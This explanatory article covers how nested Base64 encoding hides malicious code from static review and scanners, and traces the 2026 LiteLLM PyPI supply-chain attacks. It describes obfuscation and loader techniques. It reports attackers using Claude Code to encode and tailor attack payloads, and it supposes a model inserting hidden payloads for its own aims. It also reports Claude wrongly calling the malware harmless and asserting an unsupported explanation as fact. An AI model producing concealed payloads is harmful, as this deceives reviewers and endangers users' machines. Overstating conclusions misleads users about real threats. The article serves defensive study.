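# How nested encodings hide malicious code in AI-generated output, and how decoding finds it

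## How Base64 works and why repeating it hides code from static review

Nested encoding means encoding data several times, so that recovering the original requires undoing every step in turn. Each application of an encoding, compression or encryption step is a layer. Some nested encoding is ordinary, as when a program applies two layers by compressing a file and then converting it to text for sending. Malware writers use the same steps to hide code. After a layer or two, a script looks like a run of meaningless letters and digits until the program runs and turns it back into code.

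Attackers were hiding malicious code in nested encodings before AI coding tools existed. Most documented cases are in packages on public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, from which developers install shared code. The practice has become a concern for AI safety because coding agents, AI systems that write code, run commands and install packages on a user's behalf, put a lot of code that nobody has read closely onto people's machines. Often the only check on that code is static review, in which a person or program judges code by reading it, without running it. Static review does badly against encoded code largely because of how Base64, the most familiar of these encodings, works.

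### From bytes to letters

Computers store data as bytes, which are eight-bit numbers from 0 to 255. Some channels carry only plain text reliably and may damage other byte values, such as those in an image or a compressed file. Base64 avoids this by writing any data with 64 printable characters: the capital and small letters, the ten digits, and the signs + and /. *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006) sets out the standard version, which numbers these characters from 0 for A to 63 for /. Because 64 is two to the sixth power, each character can stand for exactly six bits. The encoder takes three bytes (24 bits) at a time, splits them into four groups of six bits, and looks up the character for each group.

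The harmless Python command `print("hello")` displays the word hello. Its first three characters, p, r and i, have the byte values 112, 114 and 105, which in binary join to make 011100000111001001101001. Base64 splits these bits into groups of six, 011100, 000111, 001001 and 101001, which are the numbers 28, 7, 9 and 41. In the Base64 alphabet, those numbers stand for c, H, J and p, so "pri" becomes "cHJp".

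The encoder continues this way through the command's 14 characters until two are left, the closing quotation mark and the closing bracket. Two bytes have only 16 bits, so the encoder adds two zero bits to reach 18, writes three characters, and fills the fourth place with an equals sign as padding. (A single leftover byte would give two characters and two equals signs.) The result, `cHJpbnQoImhlbGxvIik=`, is also plain text, so it can be encoded again.

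| Layers of Base64 | Text | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | `print("hello")` | 14 |
| 1 | `cHJpbnQoImhlbGxvIik=` | 20 |
| 2 | `Y0hKcGJuUW9JbWhsYkd4dklpaz0=` | 28 |
| 3 | `WTBoS2NHSnVVVzlKYldoc1lrZDRka2xwYXowPQ==` | 40 |

Base64 turns n bytes of text into 4 × ⌈n/3⌉ characters (the brackets mean rounding up), so each layer adds about a third to the length. Ten layers make a script nearly eighteen times as long, which may be one reason attackers often add compression. MITRE's *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2024), an entry in a widely used public catalogue of attackers' techniques, lists InvisibleFerret, a malware family that has combined Base64 with zlib compression and reversed text.

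Decrypting data requires a key, but anyone who knows an encoding scheme can reverse it, and Base64 is widely known. Josefsson warned that the encoding "visually hides" information such as passwords without giving it any real confidentiality. He described users who reveal their password when they post a record of network traffic to illustrate another problem, because they think the encoding protects it. A reviewer can instead mistake a Base64 string for noise, even though one command would decode it.

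### Two forms of nesting, and the loader

The table shows repeated encoding, the simpler form of nesting, in which one script is encoded several times. The other form is a script within a script. The outer text decodes to a working program that contains another encoded string, and the program then decodes and runs that string.

Both forms need a loader, which is ordinary code that decodes the string and passes the result to the interpreter, because Python cannot run `cHJpbnQoImhlbGxvIik=` directly. In Python the loader can be as short as `exec(b64decode("cHJpbnQoImhlbGxvIik="))`, where `b64decode` undoes one layer and `exec` runs text as if it were part of the program. JavaScript and PHP have a function similar to `exec`, called `eval`. The hidden code that does the harm is called the payload. MITRE's catalogue lists decoding as a separate technique, *Deobfuscate/Decode Files or Information*.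 One of its examples is a macro by the hacking group APT28 that used `certutil`, a Windows certificate tool, to decode a text file.

With repeated encoding, the loader has to contain every decoding step. Three layers need three calls to the decoder, or a loop that runs three times, so anyone who reads the loader knows what to undo. A script within a script shows only the first step, and the reader learns how to decode each layer only after decoding the one before. The one-line loader above is 39 characters long, and encoding it again gives 52 characters that need a loader of the same form. The readable code therefore never grows, however deep the nesting goes. An inner layer can also use a different method, so someone who expects only Base64 gets stuck at the first layer that uses compression or a cipher.

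*CHASE* (2026) describes ethereim, a package once available on PyPI, whose installation script checked whether the computer ran Windows and, if so, decrypted a block of text and ran it. The key was stored beside the encrypted text, so this layer was hardly harder to undo than an encoding. The decrypted text was another short loader, which downloaded code from a website and ran it. A reviewer who decrypted the visible layer would have found only another `exec` and a web address, because the payload itself was never in the package.

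A loader only has to be readable to the interpreter. Ryan, Ifti and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Malicious Logic*, labelled the suspicious statements in 370 malicious Python packages by hand and found loaders that spell out "base64" and "b64decode" as lists of numbers, then assemble them when the program runs. Pandya (2025), in *Obfuscation 101*, gives a JavaScript example in which the code assembles a command from fragments just before `eval` runs it. Both are forms of obfuscation, which means rewriting code so that it does the same thing but is hard to understand. Obfuscation can disguise the loader, but the file must still contain working, unencoded code that turns data into instructions.

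### What a reader or a scanner finds

Someone skimming a proposed change looks for anything that stands out as wrong, such as an unfamiliar web address or a command that deletes files. With an encoded payload, they see only one short line of code and a string with no words in it. Josefsson's standard forbids encoders to insert line breaks unless another specification requires them, so even a long script becomes a single line, most of which runs off the edge of the screen.

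The malicious part is also small. Of the 90,527 lines of code Ryan and colleagues counted in their packages, 7.1% were malicious, and the average suspicious statement took up about two lines. They recorded 226 instances of hiding by encoding and 29 by encryption. In their pilot study, they found that labeling one package properly takes 75 to 120 minutes. Few people spend even a tenth of that time on a package they just want to use, though a working reviewer would need less time than a researcher.

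A keyword search is faster than a person, but it fails because the words it looks for are no longer in the file. These might be words such as `print` or, in a real review, the names of functions that open network connections or read saved passwords. Searching for their encoded forms helps only to a point. Perishable Press' *Examples of Nested Encoding* points out that each further layer requires another set of search terms. The search can still find the names in the loader if the attacker has not broken them up.

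A signature is more specific than a keyword. It identifies malware that someone has already caught, for instance by a sequence of bytes that appears in every copy. It works as long as those bytes stay the same, and one layer of Base64 changes them all. The same payload also has many encoded forms, because the characters a letter turns into depend on its position in its group of three. Adding a line break before `print("hello")` doesn't change what the command does, but it changes the encoded text from `cHJpbnQoImhlbGxvIik=` to `CnByaW50KCJoZWxsbyIp`, and the two strings share no group of four. Some decoders also skip characters outside the alphabet instead of rejecting the text, and Josefsson noted in 2006 that these ignored characters could defeat a string comparison. According to MITRE, encoding can cause static signatures to miss content that is revealed only when the file runs, and attackers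 add "redundant layers" for further protection.

A scanner that can't read a string's content can still measure how hard it is to guess the next character from the character frequencies alone. The usual measure is Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the share of the text that consists of the character x and the result is in bits per character. *Rare Not Random*, a blog post on finding leaked passwords, compares aaaaaa111111 with xA9fP2qL0sRw. The first string scores exactly 1 bit because it uses two characters equally often, while the second has twelve different characters and scores 3.58.

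For whole program files, entropy is calculated over bytes. A byte has 256 possible values, so the maximum is 8 bits, and compressed or encrypted data comes close to it. *Adversarially Robust Assembly Language Model for Packed Executables Detection* (2025) reports that most studies treat a program as packed, meaning that its real code is stored inside it in compressed or encrypted form, when it scores 7.0 or more. Base64 text uses only 64 characters, so its entropy can't exceed log₂ 64, or 6 bits per character (the one or two equals signs at the end make no practical difference). A compressed payload that would score nearly 8 as raw bytes therefore scores 6 or below in Base64, because the same information is spread over a third more characters, and a scanner with its limit at 7.0 will pass it.

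Scanners made for source code set the limit lower. The tool *detect secrets*, which searches code for passwords and keys that developers left in by mistake, uses a default of 4.5 bits for Base64 strings. The lines in the table above score 3.52, 4.12, 4.31 and 4.72, so only the triple-encoded one exceeds that limit. The scores rise mostly because the lines get longer. A text of n characters cannot score higher than log₂ n, so nothing shorter than 23 characters can reach 4.5. CredSweeper, another scanner for leaked credentials, adjusts for length by raising its limit from 3.8 bits for strings of 18 characters to 5.0 for strings of 60 or more.

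Real payloads run to hundreds or thousands of characters, so this kind of limit will usually catch them, but it also flags harmless data. *ViPER* (2026) describes a 2015 evaluation in which entropy limits raised too many false alarms because compressed archives, self-extracting installers and media files score as high as packed malware. Embedded images and keys cause the same problem in source code. According to the documentation of *detect secrets*, a lower limit finds more but also raises more false alarms. Xygeni's *Base-64 encoded text* rule reports any Base64 string with enough entropy. Its description says that a long string without good reason could hint at a backdoor, yet the finding's severity is only "info". The rule does not examine the code around the string, so it has little basis for a higher rating.

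The most thorough static tools do look at the code around it by following data flow, usually with taint tracking. *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert* (2026) explains that taint tracking checks whether data from an untrusted source, such as a field in a web request, can reach a sensitive sink, such as a function that runs commands, without first being made safe. The tool follows data through assignments, parameters and return values in the code it has. For library calls, it relies on hand-written summaries of what each function does with its input, and it does not track data through a call that has no summary.

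Encoded payloads cause three problems here. First, the string is a constant in the file rather than input from a web request, so a tool that looks for ordinary vulnerabilities would not treat it as untrusted. Second, if nobody has written a summary for the decoding function, the tool loses track of the data at that call. A malware detector can solve both problems by treating the decoder's output as suspect and reporting when it reaches `exec`. Third, even that tool cannot analyse the functions inside the payload or follow their calls, because they do not exist as code until the string is decoded.

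In *TaintRadar*, Rizk, Ben Hmida and Eshete (2026) list `eval` among the features that their PHP analyser treats only as a place where an attacker might inject code, with the remark "may miss". The analyser does not trace what the evaluated code does. *PyFEX* (2026) reports that the scanners it tested against evasive Python packages could not reliably recognise such hidden blocks as malicious without information from running the code.

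How a tool reports this blind spot matters, because a verdict of "not reachable" amounts to an instruction to stop looking, as Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026) put it in *When Static Reachability Says No*. They compared a static tool's verdicts with what two Python programs did when they ran. Of the functions the tool had declared unreachable, 113 of 123 ran in asciinema and 19 of 24 ran in Sublist3r. The programs are not a random sample, since the researchers chose cases where the tool disagreed with a hand-drawn call graph. The missed calls also had nothing to do with encoding and came from everyday Python, such as a function or class passed as a value. Still, if a tool can miss calls that appear in the source in plain text, its failure to report code that has not been decoded yet is very weak evidence that no such code will run.

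### What stays visible, and why banning Base64 would not work

The loader and the long string usually remain visible after repeated encoding. The loader is the better clue. In the files that *CASHEWS* (2026) examined, reachable code that runs text as code was 7.3 times more frequent in malicious files than in harmless ones. The string is less dependable because it can be stored outside the package. Check Point Research's *Check Point CloudGuard Spectral exposes new obfuscation techniques for malicious packages* (2022) describes a PyPI package, apicolor, whose installation script downloaded a picture, extracted Base64-encoded Python hidden in it, and passed the output to `exec`. The package itself contained no long string, but its installation script's odd handling of a picture gave it away.

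A ratio of 7.3 is good evidence but not proof, since many legitimate programs also run generated code. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, call this the gap between capability and intent. An identical function call starts a build script in one package and gives an attacker control of the machine in another. Static tools analyze only the code's text, which shows what the code can do but not what it is meant to do.

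The problem is much smaller for projects that don't need to run code built at run time. *Trustworthy Runtime Error Healing in Real-World Repositories* (2026) proposes *HealCore*, a restricted version of Python for code that repairs a program after an error. HealCore excludes `exec`, `eval` and imports decided at run time. Before the repair code runs, a gate checks every element of it and rejects anything outside the permitted set. Base64 strings do no harm under this rule, because the repair code has no permitted way to run what they contain. Few general-purpose projects could work within these restrictions, though.

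Banning Base64 itself would be even harder. Web pages and style sheets use it to carry small images. Security certificates and the tokens that keep people logged in to websites are normally encoded in it too. GitGuardian's *Base64 Generic high entropy secret* gives sending binary data over text-only channels as the main use. Installers use it to bundle whole scripts and archives into one file, and coding agents issue harmless Base64 commands. Deliberate obfuscation also has legitimate uses. Pandya mentions companies that use it to protect their intellectual property and developers who use it to shrink their files.

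Attackers hide malicious code among these uses, and a reviewer who has learned to skip certificates will miss code disguised as one. Splunk's *Analytics Story* on the subject describes how `certutil` can wrap a Windows program as a certificate file, and MITRE lists a criminal group, Malteiro, that distributed malware through scripts encoded in Base64 certificates.

False alarms are also a reason not to ban Base64. Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) report in *One Detector Fits All* that PyPI began a trial of automatic malware scanning in 2020 and dropped it two years later because of the number of false positives. Their own detector, tuned to flag one harmless package in a thousand, scanned 91,949 PyPI packages in 37 days, or about 2,500 a day. On average, it found 2.48 malicious packages and raised 2.18 false alarms a day. A rule against Base64 that flagged one harmless package in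 ten would raise about 250 false alarms a day to find the same few malicious packages, and a registry with few staff would soon switch it off.

It would also leave most malware untouched. Guo and colleagues found that 80.3% of the 6,420 malicious npm packages in their collection used no evasion technique. They attribute this to the lack of compulsory scanning before publication, which leaves attackers with little reason to hide their code. So hiding would probably become more common if registries began to scan seriously.

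### How an encoded payload gets into AI output

An attacker can have a model write an encoded payload. MITRE records that during a breach of Mexican government systems, the attacker told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to encode an attack payload in Base64. The stated purpose was to get around restrictions on which characters the target would accept, which is close to what Base64 was made for. The case is evidence that a model will encode a payload on request, but it offers little evidence about hiding code from reviewers. According to Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports on this activity describe attackers who used several models, including Claude and GPT-4.1, to solve problems as they came up. In a separate campaign, which MITRE lists as the Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign, the attackers had Claude Code research a weakness in a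 target's systems and generate a payload tailored to it.

A model might also insert an encoded payload nobody asked for, either because someone had tampered with its training or because it was pursuing its own aim.

The agent can also bring in a payload that somebody else wrote, by installing a package or copying code from a website or repository. Most of the documented nested payloads connected to AI fall into this category, and the agent's role in them is that of a careless developer. Guo and colleagues note that npm automatically runs a package's installation scripts with the user's full privileges, before any of the user's own code calls the package. Python packages can also run code during installation, from `setup.py`, where Ryan and colleagues found 86% of the suspicious statements they labelled. A review that starts after installation may therefore begin after the loader has already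 run.

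## The LiteLLM attack of March 2026

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program call more than a hundred AI model services in one common format. Developers and their build systems install it 15 to 20 million times a week, according to PyPI's *Incident Report*. Many of them install it only because other AI tools depend on it. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, each with a payload inside several layers of Base64. In 1.82.8, the loader ran every time Python started, even if the program didn't use LiteLLM.

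LiteLLM connects to many AI services and needs a key for each, so it is a good target for theft. But Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* concludes that the attackers, a criminal group called TeamPCP, were not after AI systems in particular. They had been using stolen credentials to move from one project to the next, and LiteLLM's credentials were among those stolen.

### How the attackers got the right to publish

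PyPI lets a project upload releases with an API token, a long password meant for programs. Anyone who steals the token can publish under the project's name. LiteLLM's build pipeline, the automated jobs that test and package its code, had access to secrets that included its publishing credentials. One of those jobs ran Trivy, an open-source security scanner.

According to Trend Micro, the Trivy breach began in late February, when an intruder stole an access token from Trivy's pipeline. Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, announced the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but not all at once, and it later said that the attackers may have seen some of the new ones. On 19 March, TeamPCP used credentials that still worked to release a malicious version of Trivy, which collected passwords and keys wherever it ran. It had access to many of them because a scanner has to read most of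 what is on the machine it checks. It then ran the normal scan, and users saw nothing unusual.

Most accounts hold that LiteLLM's pipeline ran this malicious version. Korolevski and Polkovnychenko (2026), in *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, point to an installation command that always fetched the newest Trivy without verifying it. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), the Python community's advisory on the attack, also names Trivy as the source of the leak. However, Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that in the logs of sampled runs from 19 to 24 March, the command had installed version 0.69.3, which was clean. Boost Security therefore treats Trivy as a working hypothesis and thinks a developer or another job may have downloaded the malicious version by a different route. The job it examined had access to more than 230 secrets, so a single run of the malicious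 version there would have been enough to cause the leak.

The attackers used the credentials to upload version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. They didn't need to change LiteLLM's source code.

### From the one-line loader inwards

Version 1.82.8 added a file named `litellm_init.pth`, which contains a single line of 34,628 bytes. The line opens with about a hundred characters of readable code, and nearly all the rest is a Base64 string. The readable code starts another Python process, which decodes the string and passes the result to `exec`, like the one-line loader in the previous section. In the excerpt that Willison (2026) published, the string begins with `aW1wb3J0`, which is Base64 for `import`, the first word of most Python scripts.

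The string decodes to a script that Trend Micro calls the orchestrator. It contains an encryption key, the code for sending out stolen data, and another long Base64 string. That second string decodes to the collector, which searches the computer for secrets. The last encoded script is a backdoor that stays on the machine and fetches further programs from the attackers.

| Base64 steps to undo | Script | What it does |
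|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loader | Starts a Python process that decodes and runs the orchestrator |
| 1 | Orchestrator | Runs the collector, encrypts what it finds and sends it away |
| 2 | Collector | Searches for passwords and keys, installs the backdoor |
| 3 | Backdoor | Checks regularly for new programs to run |

Published analyses disagree about the number of layers because they count different things. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026), HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) and Boost Security describe double Base64 encoding, which matches the two decoding steps between the file and the credential-stealing code. Trend Micro describes three layers, one for each encoded script. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* also describes three layers but divides them by function, so its first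 layer covers both launching the attack and sending the data.

The number of encoding layers around the backdoor is slightly uncertain. Trend Micro's overview lists the backdoor beside the collector as part of the orchestrator, which could mean that only two decoding steps are needed to reach it. In the detailed description, however, the collector installs the backdoor, so the collector most likely contains the backdoor's text, which takes a third step to decode. On this reading, the collector was encoded twice and the backdoor three times.

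The attackers put one Base64-encoded script inside another, so a tool that simply decodes the string twice in a row will fail. The term "double Base64" can also be misread as meaning that they ran a single script through the encoder twice.

Accounts also differ on whether the decoded scripts ever reached the disk, where an antivirus program might have scanned them. Trend Micro reports that they ran only in memory, while Korolevski and Polkovnychenko describe code that writes the decoded payload to a temporary file. The collector certainly wrote the backdoor to disk, saving it as `sysmon.py` and registering it under the name "System Telemetry Service".

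### Why a .pth file runs whenever Python starts

A .pth file (short for "path") normally lists extra folders where Python should look for code, one per line. Whenever Python starts, its `site` module reads every .pth file in `site-packages`, the folder that holds installed packages. If a line begins with `import`, Python runs it as code, which some legitimate packages use for their setup. Python treats each line separately, which is why the attackers' loader is one long line that starts with `import`.

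Installing 1.82.8 was therefore enough to make the payload run the next time anything on the machine started Python. That could happen within seconds, because pip, Python's usual installer, is a Python program and many code editors start Python in the background. Boost Security notes that the only way to prevent this is to start Python with the `-S` option, which turns off the `site` module.

According to Trend Micro, recent versions of Python skip hidden .pth files, but a proposal to stop .pth files from running code at all remains unresolved because it would break packages that rely on the feature. Skipping hidden files would not have stopped this attack, because `litellm_init.pth` was not hidden.

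Version 1.82.7 carried its payload in `proxy_server.py`, part of LiteLLM's own code. The payload ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy, the component that forwards requests to AI services. Version 1.82.8 kept this payload and added the .pth file as a second trigger. Trend Micro considers 1.82.7 easier to notice in a code review. It also cites the security company Endor Labs, which found three variants of the payload in `proxy_server.py`, a sign that the attackers were still revising their code as they published it. HiddenLayer counts 102,293 downloads of 1.82.8, the more dangerous release, and 16,846 of 1.82.7.

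### What the payload stole

The collector looked for more than 50 kinds of secret, including keys for logging in to servers, cloud and database passwords, AI service keys and cryptocurrency wallets. It used some of them immediately. For example, if it found a key for Amazon's cloud, it used the key to copy secrets from Amazon's secret storage. If it had access to a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that run software together, it tried to install the backdoor on every machine in the cluster.

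The orchestrator then encrypted the stolen data and sent it to a LiteLLM lookalike address that the attackers had registered the day before. Researchers decoded the payload within hours, but the stolen data can be read only with a private key that the attackers kept, so even a company that recorded its network traffic can't tell from the recording what it lost. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) therefore told users to treat every credential on an affected machine as stolen. When Trend Micro published its analysis, nobody had publicly confirmed whether the attackers had used any of the stolen credentials.

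### Why reviews and checks missed it

The payload was never in LiteLLM's public source code, so reviewing that code could not have found it, even if the attackers had left it in plain text. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), the first public analysis, reported that LiteLLM's GitHub repository had no release or version tag matching 1.82.8. PyPI holds whatever someone with the project's credentials uploaded, which may differ from the code on GitHub. Developers usually read code on GitHub and install it from PyPI, assuming that the two are the same.

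*Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026), an article on Mozilla.ai's blog, identifies this mismatch as a risk to watch for. The obvious remedy is to compare each published package with the source it is supposed to come from. After the attack, LiteLLM did this for its releases from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 and found them clean. Doing this routinely is harder than it sounds because building a package often adds or changes files for legitimate reasons.

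Pip's check did not catch the malicious file either. Each package contains a list of its files with a hash for each, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. The attackers' package listed `litellm_init.pth` with the correct hash, so the check passed. Snyk explains that a matching hash confirms only that the user received the file PyPI advertised, not that the file is safe.

The encoding mattered only to people who inspected the published package. It hid the attackers' web address and the names of the password files from keyword searches, but it left the loader in plain view. The loader is a one-line file that runs whenever Python starts and contains `subprocess`, `base64` and `exec`. Snyk suggests checking new packages for this combination but says that no widely used pip plugin does so automatically.

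Sonatype, which sells a product that blocks malicious packages, says its tools flagged both versions within seconds, but does not explain what triggered the detection. GCVE's *MAL-2026-2144 (PYSEC-2026-2)* (2026) lists a finding on 1.82.8 at 11:15 UTC by a system that runs packages and monitors their behavior. Neither system stopped the general public from installing the releases. Trend Micro says the discovery that stopped the installs was accidental.

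### The bug that gave it away

Callum McMahon works at FutureSearch, a company that offers AI research tools. On 24 March his code editor, Cursor, automatically started an MCP server, a small program that gives AI applications access to outside tools or data. The server depended on LiteLLM without specifying a version, so uvx, the tool that launched it, downloaded the newest release, which was only minutes old. FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* stresses that the software was working as usual and that nobody had tricked an AI model.

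McMahon's computer soon slowed almost to a halt. It was running about 11,000 processes, including many Python commands that called `exec` on a Base64 string. After a forced restart, he traced the problem to LiteLLM with help from Claude, which had at first mistaken the string for a harmless command of its own.

The cause was an accidental endless loop between the loader and the .pth file. The loader started a new Python process to run the payload. Like any Python process, the new one read the .pth files at startup, which launched the loader again. FutureSearch describes the growth in processes as exponential. The payload's structure would explain this, because each orchestrator also ran the collector as a separate Python process, which launched the loader again. Each orchestrator therefore led to two others, and fourteen doublings turn one process into more than 11,000.

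Version 1.82.7 had no .pth file, so it could not have failed this way. Adding the file let the attackers reach every Python program on a machine, but it also made their malware hard to miss. Trend Micro thinks the malware might have run unnoticed for days or weeks without the bug.

FutureSearch calls the mistake "likely vibe-coded", meaning that the attackers probably let an AI write the code without checking it closely. FutureSearch bases this opinion on how sloppy the mistake was, but human programmers make similar mistakes. The group evidently works with AI, since Snyk reports that another of TeamPCP's tools uses an AI agent to pick targets, but nothing published about the LiteLLM payload establishes who or what wrote it.

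### How far it spread

PyPI received the first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. It quarantined LiteLLM, which stops new installations, 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload. LiteLLM says the versions were available for about 40 minutes, and Snyk says roughly three hours. PyPI's figure is the most reliable because PyPI runs the registry and has its records.

The attackers used part of this time to bury the warning. At 11:48 UTC a report of the malware appeared on LiteLLM's public issue page. Snyk found that about an hour later, 73 accounts posted 88 comments there in 102 seconds. The accounts belonged to real developers whose logins had been stolen, and Boost Security found that the comments repeated a few phrases, such as "Thanks, that helped!" The attackers also closed the report from a LiteLLM maintainer's account they had taken over.

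PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. FutureSearch's lower figure of 47,000 covers only 46 minutes. The number of infected machines is unknown. It is probably smaller than the number of downloads, because build servers often download a package again for every job, and version 1.82.7 did nothing until a program loaded the proxy.

LiteLLM normally sees about 1,700 installations a minute, or about 258,000 in 2 hours and 32 minutes. The malicious versions accounted for a little under half of that. PyPI concludes that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations take the latest version, whatever it is. Nobody reviewed the attackers' upload before these users installed it.

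### What PyPI recommends

PyPI's recommendations include a waiting period, or "dependency cooldown". Users set their installer to ignore any release younger than, say, three days, which gives others time to find and report malware. A one-day wait would have blocked both malicious LiteLLM versions. The wait also delays urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises combining it with a scanner that looks for known vulnerabilities. Two popular update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the wait for security fixes by default.

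A waiting period also works only if somebody finds the malware before it ends. The person who raised the alarm had installed the release within minutes, and he noticed the malware because it crashed his computer. If everyone had waited and the attackers had made no mistake, the researchers and automated systems that examine new releases would have had to find it.

PyPI also recommends lock files. A lock file records the exact version and hash of every package that a project uses, and the installer refuses anything else. A plain list of version numbers, such as the output of `pip freeze`, is not a lock file because it has no hashes. Specifying exact versions would still have been enough in this attack. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of its proxy, specified its versions and was not affected. However, anyone who updated a lock file while 1.82.8 was available could have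 recorded the malicious version and its valid hash.

PyPI recommends that package maintainers use Trusted Publishers. A project specifies which automated workflow, on GitHub for example, may publish its releases, and PyPI gives that workflow a short-lived token, so the project doesn't have to store a permanent one. A thief would have to use the short-lived token at once, whereas the attackers could have held LiteLLM's stolen token for days. Releases can also carry a signed record of the workflow that produced them, so users can see when one arrived by another route, as both malicious versions did. LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishers after the attack, as did Telnyx, whose package the same campaign hit three days later.

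### A second compromise in October

On 21 October 2026 attackers published another malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.107.0, this time through the project's own release process. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the break-in to a key for an internal tool that someone at LiteLLM had put in a public repository in May. The staff noticed and removed the file containing the key but never cancelled the key itself. In October the attacker used it to reach the GitHub account of the organisation's owner, pointed the release process at a malicious repository, and approved the release with logins stolen from other engineers. The release appeared at about 11:40 UTC, and PyPI had frozen it by 13:23.

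LiteLLM said its pipeline "built, signed and published" the malware. Trusted publishing offers little protection against this, because the record of where a release came from would look normal. A waiting period or an existing lock file would still have protected users.

The October release used less encoding than the March payload, which had Base64 inside Base64. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found a 12-byte .pth file containing the command `import cook`. This loaded a second file, `cook.py`, which decoded a single layer of Base64, decompressed the result and ran it. The .pth file itself contained nothing suspicious, so a check that searches .pth files for `base64` or `exec` would have to follow the import to find the loader. A third file held a backdoor and another copy of the stealer.

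The package again differed from its source, and the difference was harder to see. PyPI offers many packages in two forms, a source archive and a ready-built version called a wheel, which pip normally installs. The malicious files were in all seven wheels but not in the GitHub repository or the source archive. The only trace in the archive was a line added to a configuration file to make the build tool include a folder named `cook`. Singh found the line by comparing every file in the archive with the repository. Four other files had also been edited, but those edits were harmless, since legitimate LiteLLM releases contain them too.

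GCVE's entry for the attack contains two opposite verdicts on 1.107.0. The main text describes the stealer and the backdoor in detail. Below it is a report dated 29 October from Amazon Inspector, an automated security service, which found no code that steals credentials and nothing unusual in the .pth file. The report does not specify which files Amazon Inspector examined. The source archive contained almost nothing for it to find, but if it examined a wheel, it missed a plain-text loader whose behavior other researchers had described eight days earlier.

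## How an AI assistant first judged the encoded malware harmless

In March, before Amazon Inspector's clean report in October, an AI assistant judged signs of the LiteLLM malware harmless. Callum McMahon sent his first question to Claude Code at 11:13 UTC, four minutes after he forced his frozen laptop to restart. He described the Python processes running `exec(base64.b64decode('...'))` and asked what had happened. Claude answered that the pattern was "not malware" and did not identify the malicious package until 11:40. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* contains the full conversation.

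### What changed the verdict

Claude first said that Python tools, including Claude Code itself, pass scripts to Python in Base64 to avoid trouble with quotation marks, and that one of these tools had probably got stuck in a loop. It cited a report that the laptop had saved during a forced shutdown, which showed several abandoned Python processes. Claude traced these processes to familiar programs such as Claude Code and uv, a tool that installs Python packages. It also found no suspicious programs set to start automatically.

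But the report came from a different shutdown, at 01:36 that night, about nine hours before the attackers uploaded anything to PyPI, so those processes were not running LiteLLM's malware. The detail Claude quoted from the report also did not show that the text was in Base64. It was the name of a function that Python uses to run code passed to it as text.

McMahon had photographed his screen before restarting, and he typed out the start of the encoded string. It decoded to two lines, `import subprocess` and `import tempfile`, which load Python's standard tools for starting other programs and creating temporary files. Claude called this "consistent with" a script from Claude Code. It asked for more of the string and whether every process had the same one, but the rest of the string had run off the edge of the screen. Claude stated as fact in its next answer that the two lines were the start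 of a Claude Code wrapper, although it had learned nothing more about them.

McMahon then pointed out that the overnight shutdown was probably unrelated. Claude reconstructed a timeline of the morning from the remaining logs. The timeline included the download of LiteLLM at 10:58, just before the processes began to multiply, but Claude still blamed Cursor, McMahon's code editor, which had been installing an update at the time. It recommended turning off automatic updates.

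Claude changed its verdict when a disk search it had started in the background found `litellm_init.pth`. The encoded string in this file began with the characters McMahon had typed from his photograph. The file belonged to a package downloaded that morning, and Python would run the file every time it started up. Claude could now decode the whole string, which contained code to collect passwords and send them to an outside address. It told McMahon that the code was malware and listed the credentials he should replace.

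When McMahon asked for confirmation, Claude also pointed to an empty file named `sysmon.py`, created at 11:07. The restart had apparently interrupted the malware just before it could write its backdoor there. Claude had missed the file earlier because it had checked scheduled jobs and the system's startup lists, but not the folder containing it.

FutureSearch says it took "some healthy skepticism" to get Claude to look for malice, and asks whether AI companies should train their models to be more aware of such attacks. It also credits Claude with enabling a developer without security training to do this work. Both points are fair, because McMahon might have given up without Claude's help in searching the laptop, but he might also have stopped at its first answer.

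A similar case had begun five days earlier. Huntress' *Codex Red* describes a developer who told Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that his computer's fans were very loud. Codex suggested limiting the processor's speed, which quieted the fans. The developer considered the problem solved, but a hidden program kept using the computer to mine cryptocurrency. Codex and Claude had each offered an everyday explanation for a symptom of malware. Two cases aren't enough to tell how often this happens, but everyday explanations are usually right, so an assistant has to look for evidence against them.

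### Reading the payload without running it

McMahon next asked Claude to print the malicious script without running it. This is possible because decoding Base64 only converts one text into another. For the harmless command from the first section, `print(b64decode("cHJpbnQoImhlbGxvIik="))` displays the hidden command, and replacing `print` with `exec` would run it. Printing LiteLLM's decoded outer string revealed only the orchestrator, so reading the collector required a second decoding.

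Even decoding LiteLLM's payload was slightly risky. Starting the Python installation that contained `litellm_init.pth` would have launched the malware before Python decoded anything. Claude had already deleted the two copies it found. The `base64` command on macOS and Linux avoids the problem because it doesn't use Python.

Before accusing LiteLLM, McMahon wanted to rule out another source for the file. He asked Claude to download the package again inside a Docker container, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer, and warned it not to run the code by accident. LiteLLM comes as a wheel, a zip archive that a program can read without installing. The fresh copy contained the same file.

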